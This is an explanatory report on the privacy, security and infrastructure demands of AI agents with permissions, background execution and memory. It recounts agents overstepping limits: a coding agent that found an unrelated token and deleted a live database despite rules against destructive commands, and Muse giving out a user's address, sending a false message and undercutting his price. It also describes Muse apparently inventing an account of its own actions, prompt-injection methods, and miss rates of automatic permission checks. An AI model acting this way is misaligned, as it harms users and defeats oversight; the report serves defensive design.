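# Permissions, background execution and persistent memory in AI agents: the privacy, security and infrastructure obligations they create

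## What permissions, background execution and memory add to an agent

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the software carries it out, and the model reads the result and chooses again. A chatbot answers a message and stops. Grantham-Philips (2026), in *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*, notes that agents and chatbots use the same kind of model and that the loop lets an agent take further steps while its user is looking elsewhere. In the autumn of 2026, large technology companies began offering such agents to the public as personal assistants. Meta released one called Muse in the United States on September 8, and OpenAI released dots, assistants inside ChatGPT that keep working between conversations, on September 29.

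These assistants combine three features. A permission is a standing or one-time grant that lets an agent read certain data or take certain actions. Background execution is work that a schedule or an event starts without a message from the user, often while the user is absent. Persistent memory is information that an agent stores in one session and loads in later ones. Each feature makes an agent more useful but also creates something that someone must protect, account for or pay for.

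### How an agent works

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a mailbox or move a meeting on its own. Developers supply that ability through tools, which are ordinary software functions such as "search the mailbox" or "create a calendar event". The model's instructions come with a written description of each tool. When a task calls for a tool, the model writes a request in a fixed format that names the tool and gives the details. A program around the model, called the runtime, runs the function, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The cycle ends when the model writes an answer instead of a request, or when the runtime reaches a limit on time or steps.

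The runtime can enforce safety rules because it performs the actions that the model only proposes. For example, it can block every email until the user clicks to approve it, whatever the model writes. Instructing the model to "always ask first" makes it likely to ask but does not guarantee that it will.

The model also keeps nothing from one call to the next. Everything it takes into account must fit in its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at one time. The window has to hold the user's request, the tool descriptions and every result so far, so a long job can fill it. Many runtimes then use compaction, which replaces the working history with a shorter summary so that the agent can continue. Details that the summary omits no longer affect the model's choices.

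### One assistant with each feature added

A museum emails a freelance translator to ask for a call on Tuesday at three about an exhibition catalogue. If the translator's agent has no access to any account, it can work only from what the translator supplies, so the translator pastes in the message, types out Tuesday's appointments and copies the finished draft reply back into the mail program.

The translator then connects the mailbox and the calendar. Every permission has a scope, the set of data and actions it covers, and email scopes often separate reading from sending. Muse users choose which to allow when they connect their mail, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026). With read access, the agent can find the museum's message, check Tuesday in the calendar, and search older mail for the contract that sets the catalogue's deadline, which the translator might not have thought to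 paste in. With write access, it can add the call to the calendar and send the reply.

Even when a request concerns one message, permission to read mail may give an agent access to years of correspondence, much of it written by other people. Veronica Rivera, a security and privacy researcher at Georgia Tech, told Grantham-Philips that an agent reading an inbox also reads what friends and family sent, "even if they never explicitly agreed to that". Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto said in the same article that a user can withdraw access later but cannot take back data the agent has already read.

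So far the translator has had to start every job. With background execution, the agent can start on a schedule, such as every morning, or in response to an event. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes*, since August 25, 2026 some paying users have been able to let a new Gmail message start a task through a webhook, an automatic notice that one service sends another when something changes. If the museum writes at midnight, the translator can find a draft reply at breakfast, already checked against the calendar. Actions that need approval pause until the user reviews them.

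Some agents also look for work that nobody assigned. *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (Riley, 2026) describes an early tester who had forgotten to bill a publication. His agent found the omission, prepared the invoice and waited for his approval before sending it. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) recounts a demonstration in which a dot detects that its user is working through dinner, checks the calendar and suggests two food deliveries with prices. It orders only after the user has picked one and approved the details. To help in this way, an agent must read the user's accounts without being asked, so the user no longer chooses when it looks or what it looks at.

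Without persistent memory, the translator would have to explain in every new session that mornings are for translating and calls should be after two. Handling the mail does not change the model's parameters, so the runtime writes notes to storage and later copies the relevant ones into the context window. In *Security of OpenClaw Agents*, a survey of one open-source agent framework, Wang, Ba and colleagues (2026) distinguish three stores. Working memory holds the intermediate results of the current task. Short-term memory holds recent conversations, commonly in a small database on the same machine. Long-term memory holds preferences and accumulated knowledge, often in a database that finds entries by similarity of meaning. With long-term memory, the assistant can offer the museum a different hour without being reminded of the translator's schedule, and address the curator as formally as it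 did last time.

A memory can come from someone other than the user. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and content from connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources. A sentence in a client's email could therefore influence how the assistant treats other clients months later.

### Prompt injection

Connecting an agent to a mailbox lets strangers put text in front of the model. Suppose a newsletter contains a line in pale grey type asking any assistant that reads it to finish with a recipe for lentil soup. When the translator asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the agent adds the recipe at the end. This is a harmless case of prompt injection, in which a model wrongly treats text in a web page, message or file as an instruction. The newsletter's sender has no account with the assistant and no permission from the translator, but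 has still determined part of the output. A malicious sender could use the same method to ask for the translator's last five invoices. Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent that is summarising a web page when it reads hidden text telling it to disclose information from its context.

Ordinary software avoids most of this kind of confusion by keeping commands separate from data. A mail program that displays the words "delete all my messages" deletes nothing, because the text of a message never reaches the part of the program that executes commands. A language model lacks this separation because it receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the newsletter as one sequence of text and processes all of it with the same computation. Developers put markers around the different parts and train the model to give the user's words more weight than the newsletter's. This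 lowers the rate of failure, but the model learns only a tendency, and an attacker can keep trying new wordings until one works. Attackers can also forge the markers. Wang and colleagues cite work showing that forged markers in outside content blur the boundary between what the user wrote and what a tool returned.

Better markers would not remove a second difficulty, which is that people often want an agent to act on what a message asks for. If the translator tells the assistant to "sort out whatever the museum needs", its job is to follow requests in the museum's email, and it has to judge which ones the translator would endorse. A rule to ignore every instruction found in an email would protect the assistant from this attack but prevent it from doing much of the work.

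OpenAI states in its help pages that the defences in dots "help reduce the risk" of unwanted actions, "but they do not eliminate it" (quoted by the security news site Xcelcor in *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you*, 2026). Anyone who builds or approves an agent with access to outside text should assume that some injected instructions will get through, and plan for what the agent could do next.

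### The products of late 2026

The assistants on sale differ most in whose computer they run on. Muse runs on a virtual machine, a software-defined computer that Meta sets aside for each user in its own data centres. Each dot also has its own cloud computer and browser. Riley reports that it can reach more than 4,000 apps through OpenAI's plugins and, with permission, the owner's laptop. On December 2, 2026, OpenAI extended dots to its cheaper Plus plan and let them sign in to websites with saved logins after the user approves. At launch, OpenAI did not offer dots to individual subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK, but its *Getting started with your dot* now lists all three as supported regions.

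OpenClaw and Hermes Agent are open-source projects that people install on their own hardware or a cheap rented server. Peter Steinberger created OpenClaw, which a foundation now looks after, and the company Nous Research builds Hermes Agent. *Your AI agent will run your errands* (Mithun MK, 2026) profiles an IT consultant in Bengaluru who runs OpenClaw at home. One module summarises the previous day's important Gmail messages, another tracks the expiry dates of groceries, and a third switches on a PC and vacuums chosen rooms.

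| Product | Where it runs | What it can reach | Whether it acts unprompted | What it keeps | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse | A dedicated virtual machine in Meta's cloud | Apps the user connects, and the web through its own browser | Yes: it makes suggestions and continues tasks after the user closes the app | Details that matter to the user, who can tell it to "forget" specific ones | Meta |
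| Dots | A cloud computer for each dot; the owner's laptop with permission | Over 4,000 apps, and websites where the user approves a login | Yes, but with read-only app connections when it has no assigned task | Preferences and context, starting from ChatGPT memory; users cannot view or delete single dot memories | OpenAI, Riley, Xcelcor |
| OpenClaw | The user's own device or a server | Files, command line, browser and connected services | Yes: it runs continuously | Conversations, preferences and accumulated knowledge | Wang and colleagues |
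| Hermes Agent | The user's own hardware or a rented server | Messaging apps, calendar, email and files | Yes: users can largely leave it to work alone | A standing file that sets out its role and limits | Mithun MK |

Gemini Spark, from Google, and Grok Bot, from Elon Musk's X, are also in this market. According to Mithun MK, Gemini Spark reads email, shops and runs errands for its users. Grok Bot has been in beta since August.

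### The obligations and who bears them

An obligation is something that a provider, a deployer (an organisation that puts an agent to use) or a user must do because a feature exists, whether law, security or running costs require it. Privacy obligations are to collect no more personal information than the task needs, limit who can read it and delete it when required. Security obligations are to guard against misuse of the agent's access, whether by an attacker or through the agent's own mistakes. Infrastructure obligations are to keep the agent running and under control, which takes computers, storage, valid credentials, logs and a way to stop it. One stored sentence can create all three kinds. If the assistant notes that the curator is on sick leave until March, someone has to store the note, keep outsiders from reading or altering it, and be able to find it if the curator asks for its removal.

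Up to four parties share this work. The model provider trains and serves the language model. The product company builds the runtime, chooses the tools and sets the defaults. An employer may decide which staff can use the agent and on which data. The user grants the permissions. One firm can fill more than one role, as OpenAI does by supplying both dots and the model behind them, and as Meta does with Muse.

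OpenClaw divides the roles among more parties. The model may come from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or DeepSeek, and the code comes from an open-source project. The person who installs it must host it, update it and keep passwords safe, which Meta does for Muse users. Running an agent at home keeps the stored data on the owner's hardware, but the text of each request still goes to the model provider unless the model also runs locally. The owner also has to do a system administrator's work, which many owners are not trained for.

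Employers acquire duties even when they do nothing. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) presents shared agents that work within permissions set by their organisation, which presumes that someone there has set them carefully. Since November 18, 2026, dots have been on by default in eligible enterprise, education and healthcare workspaces unless an administrator opts out. Riley reports that OpenAI has also shown an early version of specialist agents, each of which the employer sets up for one narrow job, such as processing invoices, with its own identity and login details. Because such an agent does not use an employee's account, the employer has to manage its access directly, much as it would for a new member of staff.

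### Why the features compound

Suppose the translator, before a trip, tells the assistant to move this Thursday's calls, and the assistant stores the note "does not take calls on Thursdays". With memory alone, the false note leads to a poor suggestion in a later conversation, which the translator corrects immediately. If the agent also runs in the background every half hour, it starts 336 times a week, and each run may load the note and apply it to new mail before the translator has read any of that mail.

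The consequences depend on the agent's permissions. An agent that can only read produces a misleading summary. If it can edit the calendar, it may clear Thursdays for months ahead. If it can send mail, it sends clients refusals, and the translator learns of the problem when one of them complains. Clients' replies ("understood, no Thursdays") then arrive in the mailbox, and the agent treats them as further evidence for the note.

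An attacker can exploit the same chain by planting the note. Wang and colleagues warn that poisoned content can influence an agent long after its source has disappeared, so deleting a malicious email does not remove what the agent stored from it. Permissions also persist. A dot that signs in to a website with the user's approval stays signed in until the session expires. Grantham-Philips reports that one Muse user's agent gave a stranger his home address under an "always allow" setting. He had misunderstood how much the setting covered and expected the agent to check with him first.

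Designers can reduce the risk at any step in the chain. Under OpenAI's read-only rule for unassigned work, a dot that looks for ways to help in the background cannot change anything or send a message. But if the agent can save what it reads, a false entry stored during a read-only run could take effect in a later session that has permission to send. Better memory and closer supervision make errors rarer or shorter, but only the scope of the permissions limits the loss from an unforeseen error.

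## Deciding what the agent may reach

Security engineers grant access by the principle of least privilege, under which a program should hold only the permissions its task requires, and only for as long as the task lasts. This is harder to apply to an agent than to ordinary software. The developer of a calendar widget knows every request it will make, but nobody can list in advance what an agent will need to "sort out whatever the museum needs". People therefore tend to grant broad access and hope that the agent uses little of it.

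### How an agent gets access

Most connections between an agent and an online account use OAuth, a standard that lets one program act on an account at another service without having the password. When the translator connects a mailbox, the assistant sends the browser to the mail company's own sign-in page, which lists the scopes the assistant is requesting. If the translator approves, the mail company issues an access token, a string of characters that the assistant attaches to every later request. The mail company's server checks the token each time and refuses any request outside the approved scopes, whatever instructions the model has read.

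OAuth grants too much because each service defines a few scopes that must suit every program. A scope for reading mail normally covers the whole mailbox, even if the task needs only the museum's letters. Google's scope for writing Gmail drafts also allows sending them. Some services let the user narrow the grant. *Scopes and user consent*, a help page from the software hosting company Railway, describes a consent screen where users choose which projects to share. Railway also limits the token to the user's own permissions, so a program that requests administrator access from an ordinary member gets only a member's access.

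Operating-system permissions control which files and programs an application can use on the user's computer. On iPhones and iPads, no app can open another app's data by default (Reuters, *Apple says it will flag AI requests for Mac data*, 2026). Even if an iPhone user agrees to everything an app like Muse asks for, the app cannot read email or iMessages, because Apple offers no permission for that (Gruber, *Apple Is Going to Further Tighten the Screws on Full Disk Access*, 2026). Macs do have such a permission, called Full Disk Access, which opens mail, messages, browsing history and almost everything else on the startup drive at once. It also bypasses the limits that OAuth sets. If the translator has given the assistant read-only access to one Gmail account, Full Disk Access lets it also read the Mac's local copies of mail from every other account, and the mail servers cannot refuse because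 they never receive a request.

An inherited session has no scopes. When a person logs in to a website, the site stores a small file called a cookie in the browser to recognise that person's later requests. An agent that works in a logged-in browser sends the same cookie, so the site treats its clicks as the user's. The agent can read an order status, but also change the delivery address or close the account. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* quotes OpenAI's warning that ChatGPT agent can work with data from "websites that you have logged it into". A coding agent can also use logins saved on a programmer's computer, such as the one Railway's command-line program stores.

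### The dispute over Muse on the Mac

In September 2026 Meta released a Mac version of Muse. *Meta AI for Mac and Muse* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that the app could work with a user's files, messages, calendar, notes and mail. Later that month Jason Aten, a columnist at *Inc.* magazine, posted screenshots in which Muse asked him about a conversation he was having in Apple's Messages app. He said he had not given it access to his messages. When he asked how it knew, Muse answered, "I saw the notification previews, not your message history", but could not explain how it received the previews. In his column he accused Muse of reading private messages on his Mac.

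Meta's spokesperson Andy Stone replied that access to Messages is strictly opt-in. He said a user must turn on both Full Disk Access in macOS and a Messages connector in Muse, and can revoke access at any time. Reuters reported that Aten said he had not enabled Full Disk Access. *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS* (Heer, 2026) quotes Aten as saying that he "had explicitly declined to connect Messages" and later found the connector enabled in Muse's settings.

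Two Mac developers tested whether Muse could have read the Messages database without Full Disk Access. Reece (2026), in *Muse privacy and trust*, added code to his own app that tried to open the database, and macOS blocked it. He then had the app try to go through Terminal, which can itself hold Full Disk Access, but this brought up a system prompt that he thinks Aten would have noticed. Jeff Johnson recorded Muse's first run in a virtual machine. He found that an app can only open the relevant settings page, where the user has to grant access by hand (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *Unspecified Full Disk Access Screw Tightening*). Johnson concluded that if Muse uploaded the database, as Aten claimed, Aten must have granted Full Disk Access at some point.

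Given these tests, Full Disk Access was probably on at some point, since the alternative is a serious macOS flaw that nobody has demonstrated. The tests cannot show whether Aten understood what he was turning on. They also cannot show how the connector came to be enabled, because that setting is in Meta's software.

The order of events is also unclear. Heer finds Aten's second column confusing, but reads it as suggesting that Aten turned Full Disk Access on and then off, and that Muse could still read Messages afterward. There are two possible explanations, and neither has been confirmed. macOS may have failed to withdraw the access. Tsai's *Reporting a Full Disk Access Bug to Apple* reproduces a 2023 report that apps could still read the Mail folder after the user had revoked the permission, a case Apple closed without identifying a security issue. Alternatively, Muse may have been using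 a copy it had made while the access was on.

Muse's explanation does not help, and Reece believes the model made it up. A language model produces an account of its past actions the same way it produces any other text, so the account is weak evidence unless a log supports it. Tsai points out that macOS gives users no way to see what an app with Full Disk Access did.

### Apple's response and the developers' worry

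On October 2 Apple announced that granting Full Disk Access would require "very explicit user action". It named no company, but warned that some developers were exposing users' files, mail, messages and browsing history without those users fully understanding it, and that more capable agents would increase the risk.

Many Mac developers feared for their utilities. Apple described Full Disk Access as a feature for backup programs, but all but one of Tsai's apps use it, often to work around a missing or broken interface in macOS. His spam filter needs only the user's mail, but it has to request access to iMessages and browsing history too. Adam Engst, who publishes the Mac newsletter TidBITS, has a utility that shows which system settings have changed. It only reads files, but he must also ask for permission to write them (podfeet, 2026, *CCATP #844 — Adam Engst on Full Disk Access on macOS*).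 Heer also worried about competition, because he expected Apple to exempt Siri from the requests that other companies' assistants have to make.

Tsai had a more basic objection. People install Muse to find things in their mail or messages. If macOS lets them grant access only to everything or nothing, a more frightening warning doesn't change their options.

Apple responded on November 16 with a new permission procedure in the second test version of macOS 27.3. *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3* (Tsai, 2026) reports that the default button is now "Choose Folders", which limits the app to the protected folders that the user selects. To grant access to everything, the user must click "Bypass System Protections", confirm each type of data separately and enter a password. *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) adds that Apple divided a related permission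 for controlling the Mac into two, and that an indicator now appears when one app uses system-level access to control another. Makers of backup and assistive software can apply to keep the old procedure.

Viticci (2026), in *macOS 27.3’s Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared*, was relieved, and Gruber thought the changes gave users more control. Choosing folders does meet much of Tsai's objection, because a user can now share mail without sharing everything else. Three gaps remain in the test version:

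- There is still no read-only option, so an agent that needs to search a folder can also alter it.
- Apps cannot tell macOS which folders they need or find out which ones they received. Users have to work from the developer's instructions.
- The change applies only to new requests. Someone who gave Muse Full Disk Access in September has to withdraw it by hand.

### The deleted production database

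On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation and payment software for car-rental firms. The founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes, when it found that a credential did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database, at the hosting provider Railway.

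The agent had no credential to delete the volume, so it searched for one and found a Railway token in a file unrelated to its task. It then sent a single deletion request. The volume belonged to the live system, and within nine seconds the data and the backups stored with it were gone. Cursor's instructions and the company's own rules prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unless the user asked.

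Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses at which customers reach the software. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's write-up by Abdelwahab, confirms that the token covered the entire account, the widest access Railway offers. Railway's server checked that the token was valid and carried out the request, as it would have for one of the company's own scripts.

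The two accounts disagree about whether a narrower token was available. Crane wrote that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning that it has unlimited powers. Abdelwahab replied that developers could already limit a token to one workspace or one project, and concedes that the page for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. The limits in Railway's *Public API* support both to a degree:

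| Token | What it reaches | Could it have deleted the live database? |
|---|---|---|
| Account token (the one the agent found) | Everything the user can reach | Yes |
| Workspace token | Every project in one workspace | Yes, if the database was in that workspace |
| Project token for staging | The staging environment of one project | No |
| Project token for the live system | The live environment of one project | Apparently yes, since Railway lists no limit on types of action |
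| Token for domains only | Domain settings | No, but Railway's list has no such token |

A staging token would therefore have prevented this deletion. But Railway let developers limit where a token worked, not which actions it allowed, so if Crane needed to manage domains on the live system, even the narrowest token available would also have allowed it to delete that system's data. Qovery (2026), which sells a similar service, introduced tokens in August that developers can restrict action by action. It explained that a role allowed to modify an environment can often delete it too, and that an agent cannot judge when using that extra power is safe.

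Railway later recovered the data. It also changed its programming interface so that deletions become final only after 48 hours, as they already did on its website. This makes the mistake reversible, but the token still grants the same access.

### Choosing permissions for a task

The first step is to list the separate actions the task requires. "Handle my email" is too vague to match to a permission. The translator needs the agent to read the museum's messages, find the contract, check whether Tuesday at three is free, prepare a reply, send it and enter the call in the calendar.

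Each need then gets the narrowest scope the service offers. Ready-made choices help, such as Hugging Face's *Fine-Grained Token Presets* (2026), which let developers on that AI platform pick options such as "Read-Only" and see a summary of what the token can do. If no scope is narrow enough, the user can sometimes separate out the data the agent needs. The translator could forward the museum's mail to a second mailbox and connect the agent only to that one. A filter inside the assistant could also hide other senders, but the assistant would still hold a credential for the whole mailbox, so a fault in the filter would expose the other senders' mail.

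Reading, writing and sending need separate permissions because they cause different kinds of harm. Reading exposes information to the agent and its provider. Writing can destroy or falsify it. Sending can pass it to a stranger, and the user usually cannot take a message back. An agent that can both read and send is especially risky, since a prompt injection in one email can make it send out the contents of others. If a service does not separate these permissions, the agent's runtime can. iClarified's *ChatGPT for Mac Adds Apple Messages Plugin* (2026) describes a plugin that can read and search a user's conversations but needs approval for each message it sends.

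The agent should also have its own identity, such as a separate account, instead of borrowing the user's. The logs then show which actions were the agent's, and an administrator can suspend it without locking out a person. Giving the account a low role also limits what any token the agent obtains through it can do. Shared credentials can bypass that limit. According to Railway's *access groups*, a workspace token acts as the workspace itself, so limits on what individual members can see do not apply to it. Railway advises customers to treat such a token as administrator access. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on applying existing identity standards, including OAuth, to software agents, and asked for comments on how organisations should identify agents, authorise them and keep records of what they do.

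Credentials should expire quickly, because people forget about them and attackers steal them. The token in the PocketOS case was still valid when the agent came across it. Tsai quotes a report that the security researcher Patrick Wardle found a way for a program already running on a Mac to redirect Muse's dictation traffic and steal the token for the victim's account. Railway's OAuth access tokens expire after an hour, so an agent that works overnight also needs a refresh token, which lets it obtain new access tokens without another login. The runtime should store the refresh token where the model cannot read it, since anyone who holds it can keep renewing the access.

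The last step is to revoke the access and check that it has ended. On Railway, a deleted API token stops working immediately, but access tokens issued under an OAuth grant can work for up to an hour after the user withdraws it. A command-line login lasts until someone logs out on that machine. The tester should therefore wait an hour, repeat a request that used to succeed and read the whole reply, because Railway's main API returns a success code even for refused requests and reports the refusal in an error message. For a mailbox, the test should use a message that arrived after the withdrawal, because the agent may still have copies of older ones.

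### Data the agent has already read

Revoking a permission stops future requests but does not erase what earlier ones retrieved. By then the agent has copied text from the account into the model's context window, and parts of it may remain in conversation histories, memory entries or files on the agent's computer. The service that issued the permission cannot delete those copies because it does not control the systems that hold them.

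Bagheri told Grantham-Philips that an agent can take in a credit card account's full transaction history in less than a second. A user can turn off memory sharing between dots and ChatGPT, but this does not automatically delete what the agent has already received. Some of the data may also serve other purposes. By default, Meta can use people's queries to its models, although users can turn this off, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). A later section covers deleting stored data, which is a separate step from revoking access.

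Giving an agent too much access and cutting it back later therefore does not have the same result as starting with little. The translator can connect the calendar first and add the mailbox when a task needs it.

### The translator's permissions

The table applies the procedure to the translator's assistant. The third column shows what a typical connection grants if nobody narrows it.

| Task | Minimum scope | Scope usually granted | Excess |
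|---|---|---|---|
| Check whether Tuesday at three is free | See free and busy times in the work calendar | Read and edit all calendars | Details of private appointments; power to move or delete them |
| Read the museum's request and find the contract | Read mail to and from the museum | Read the whole mailbox | Years of mail from family, doctors and other clients |
| Prepare a reply | Create drafts | Create drafts and send mail | Power to write to anyone in the translator's name |
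| Send the finished reply | Send one message to the museum | Send any message to any address | Every other message and recipient |
| Enter the call in the calendar | Add events to the work calendar | Read and edit all calendars | Power to change or cancel existing events |
| Attach the catalogue draft from the Mac | Read one folder | Full Disk Access | Messages, browsing history and nearly all other files, with power to alter them |
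| Check a payment on the museum's supplier website | View one invoice | A logged-in browser session | Power to change the bank details or the password |

The translator can remove some of this unneeded access. With a second mailbox and a separate work calendar, the assistant can't read the family's letters or see private appointments, and copying the catalogue draft into a shared folder makes Full Disk Access unnecessary. Permission to send mail is harder to remove. If the mail service has no drafts-only scope, the credential that lets the assistant save drafts in the mailbox also lets it send them, so the runtime has to hold each message until the translator approves it.

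## Deciding when the agent must ask

If the assistant sends only two or three messages a day, the translator can read each one before it goes out. Once it also moves appointments, files documents and answers routine enquiries, it may ask for approval dozens of times a day, and reading those requests uses up much of the time the assistant was supposed to save. Whoever sets up an agent therefore has to choose which actions need approval and whether a person or a program gives it.

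### Five approval modes

| Mode | How it works | What it costs the user | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask every time | The runtime pauses before each action that changes something | Constant interruptions, and delays whenever the user is away | The user approves out of habit |
| Ask once and remember | The first answer becomes a standing rule, such as "always allow" | One decision, made before the user has seen what it will cover | The rule covers a later case that the user would have refused |
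| Ask only for listed actions | The runtime pauses for certain kinds of action, such as payments | Time to write the list and keep it current | An action that the list omits or misclassifies goes ahead |
| Let an automatic check decide | A second model allows or blocks each proposed action | Extra computing, and delays when the check blocks harmless work | The check allows a harmful action and the user never sees it |
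| Never ask | The runtime carries out whatever the model proposes | Nothing until something goes wrong | Every harmful action within the agent's permissions goes ahead |

Most products mix these modes. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system in which agents help scientists run computing jobs. By default, the system uses a list to decide when an agent must ask. An agent can edit files in the user's project folders without asking. It must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory, because a write there could change the agent's own permission settings. It must also ask before submitting a job, even if the user has turned off confirmations for routine commands.

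### The Matt Robb case

In late September 2026 Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto who reviews consumer technology, listed a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace and let Muse deal with the buyers as an experiment. Within a day, a buyer he didn't know turned up outside his house late at night. Without Robb's knowledge, Muse had accepted the buyer's offer, agreed to a pickup, given out Robb's home address and, when the buyer arrived, sent the message "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account.

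Meta later told Robb that the disclosure resulted from an "always allow" permission he had granted when he first connected Muse to his Marketplace profile. Grantham-Philips reports that Robb had also put his pickup address in a template for Muse's replies to buyers. Robb thought Muse could talk to buyers but would need his approval to agree to a sale or share his address. The permission let Muse do both without asking him, apparently because both counted as messages to buyers.

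Meta had announced that Muse checks with the user before sensitive actions, such as sending an email or making a purchase. Sentinel, a separate agent on the same virtual machine, must approve everything Muse sends to the internet. According to the technology news site SiliconANGLE, Sentinel looks for an existing policy that authorises the outgoing action. An "always allow" permission would presumably count as such a policy, so Sentinel would have had no need to prompt Robb.

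Two of Muse's errors had little to do with what Robb had permitted. The message "Yep, I'm here!" was false, whether or not Muse had permission to send it. For another item, Muse suggested to a buyer that Robb would accept $100 less than his minimum. The runtime could have enforced that minimum as a fixed number. Meta acknowledged the pricing error without further comment. Robb has since disconnected Muse from most of his apps, though he says he would consider using it again.

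### How people decide what to allow

Many people let an agent share more data than a task needs. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues recruited 205 American adults to train an imaginary assistant. Participants answered 20 questions about which personal data the assistant could pass to tools such as a travel-booking service. They could choose to share always, share this once, refuse this once or never share. In five of the questions, the assistant also requested data it did not need, and participants were warned that this could happen.

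About 83% of participants chose "always share" at least once, and only 3% never shared anything unnecessary. When participants believed a task needed the unnecessary data, they shared it 78.2% of the time. Even when they recognised it as unnecessary, they shared it in more than a third of cases. They may have shared more freely because no real data was at stake, but the researchers had opened with questions about privacy to make them more careful.

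Wu, Yang and colleagues then built a model to predict each person's answers, so that an agent could ask less often. It combines a language model that reads the person's earlier decisions with a statistical method that draws on people who decided similarly. Its predictions matched the participants' choices 85.1% of the time, and 94.4% when it made only high-confidence predictions. Accuracy was 66.9% without any history for the person, and decisions from one to four earlier queries improved it by 10.8%.

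This permission assistant would avoid many interruptions, but it learns to reproduce what people choose. The participants often shared too much, so a correct prediction can repeat the user's mistake. The model also covers only data sharing, so Muse could not have used it to predict whether Robb would accept an offer.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop examining requests after approving many of them. The most detailed figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and the later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Most of those prompts probably concerned safe commands, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. Users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude submitted for approval, which suggests that they do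 read some requests.

In a more direct test of attention, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, although approving it had no effect. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. The result also supports Anthropic's decision to replace manual approval as the default, which it was about to do.

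An independent study, *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), found more vigilance. Its 80 volunteers approved or denied an agent's requests, and those who saw a conventional prompt refused 45% of the unsafe ones. However, each volunteer made only 12 decisions, and half of the requests were unsafe. People probably look harder when they expect trouble. Everyday use is closer to Anthropic's experiment, in which one dangerous request appeared among many routine ones.

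Many users turn off some or all permission prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed.

New users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises with experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which covers an Anthropic study of millions of interactions. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, though The Decoder describes the increase as small. These users may be replacing step-by-step approval with general supervision,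 which works only while they are watching. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving, so it does not show growing trust.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt contained too little information. The reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they can't show how often each permission mode leads to harm.

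### Rules that users write in advance

Users who write rules beforehand can think about them calmly. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested such rules with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised the same simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group approved each action, and a second relied on an automatic reviewer. The third chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information.

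The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the people who wrote them blocked fewer of the excessive actions. Their blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of the group asked to approve or reject each action, and 14.5 points lower than that of the automatic reviewer. The rules also didn't reliably save time once the time spent writing them was included.

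The participants mostly postponed their decisions, choosing "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, participants approved 133 when asked, and only 15 ran under an "allow" rule. It is unclear why this group approved more than people who saw every action, because Yan compared whole designs without isolating their parts. At the least, a list made up mainly of "ask" rules leaves the user to make the same decisions as before.

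### How well automatic checks work

By November 12, 2026, interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan started in "auto mode" by default, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). In this mode, the agent can freely read files and edit those in its project. A second model reviews most other actions against the user's messages and a set of rules. If the second model blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to decide.

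Anthropic has published several error rates for the check. Yang, Zhou and colleagues independently tested it, along with the checks in OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code, in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026). The table gives the results for Claude Code.

| Test | Harmful or unauthorised actions | Share missed | Harmless or authorised actions blocked |
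|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, excessive actions from real sessions | 52 | 17% | 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions |
| Anthropic, artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% | Same sample of ordinary actions |
| Anthropic, the commands shown to the paid testers | 1,053 | 11% | Not reported |
| Yang and colleagues, original requests | 24 | 54% | 37% of 52 |
| Yang and colleagues, requests with clear limits | 24 | 8% | 2% |

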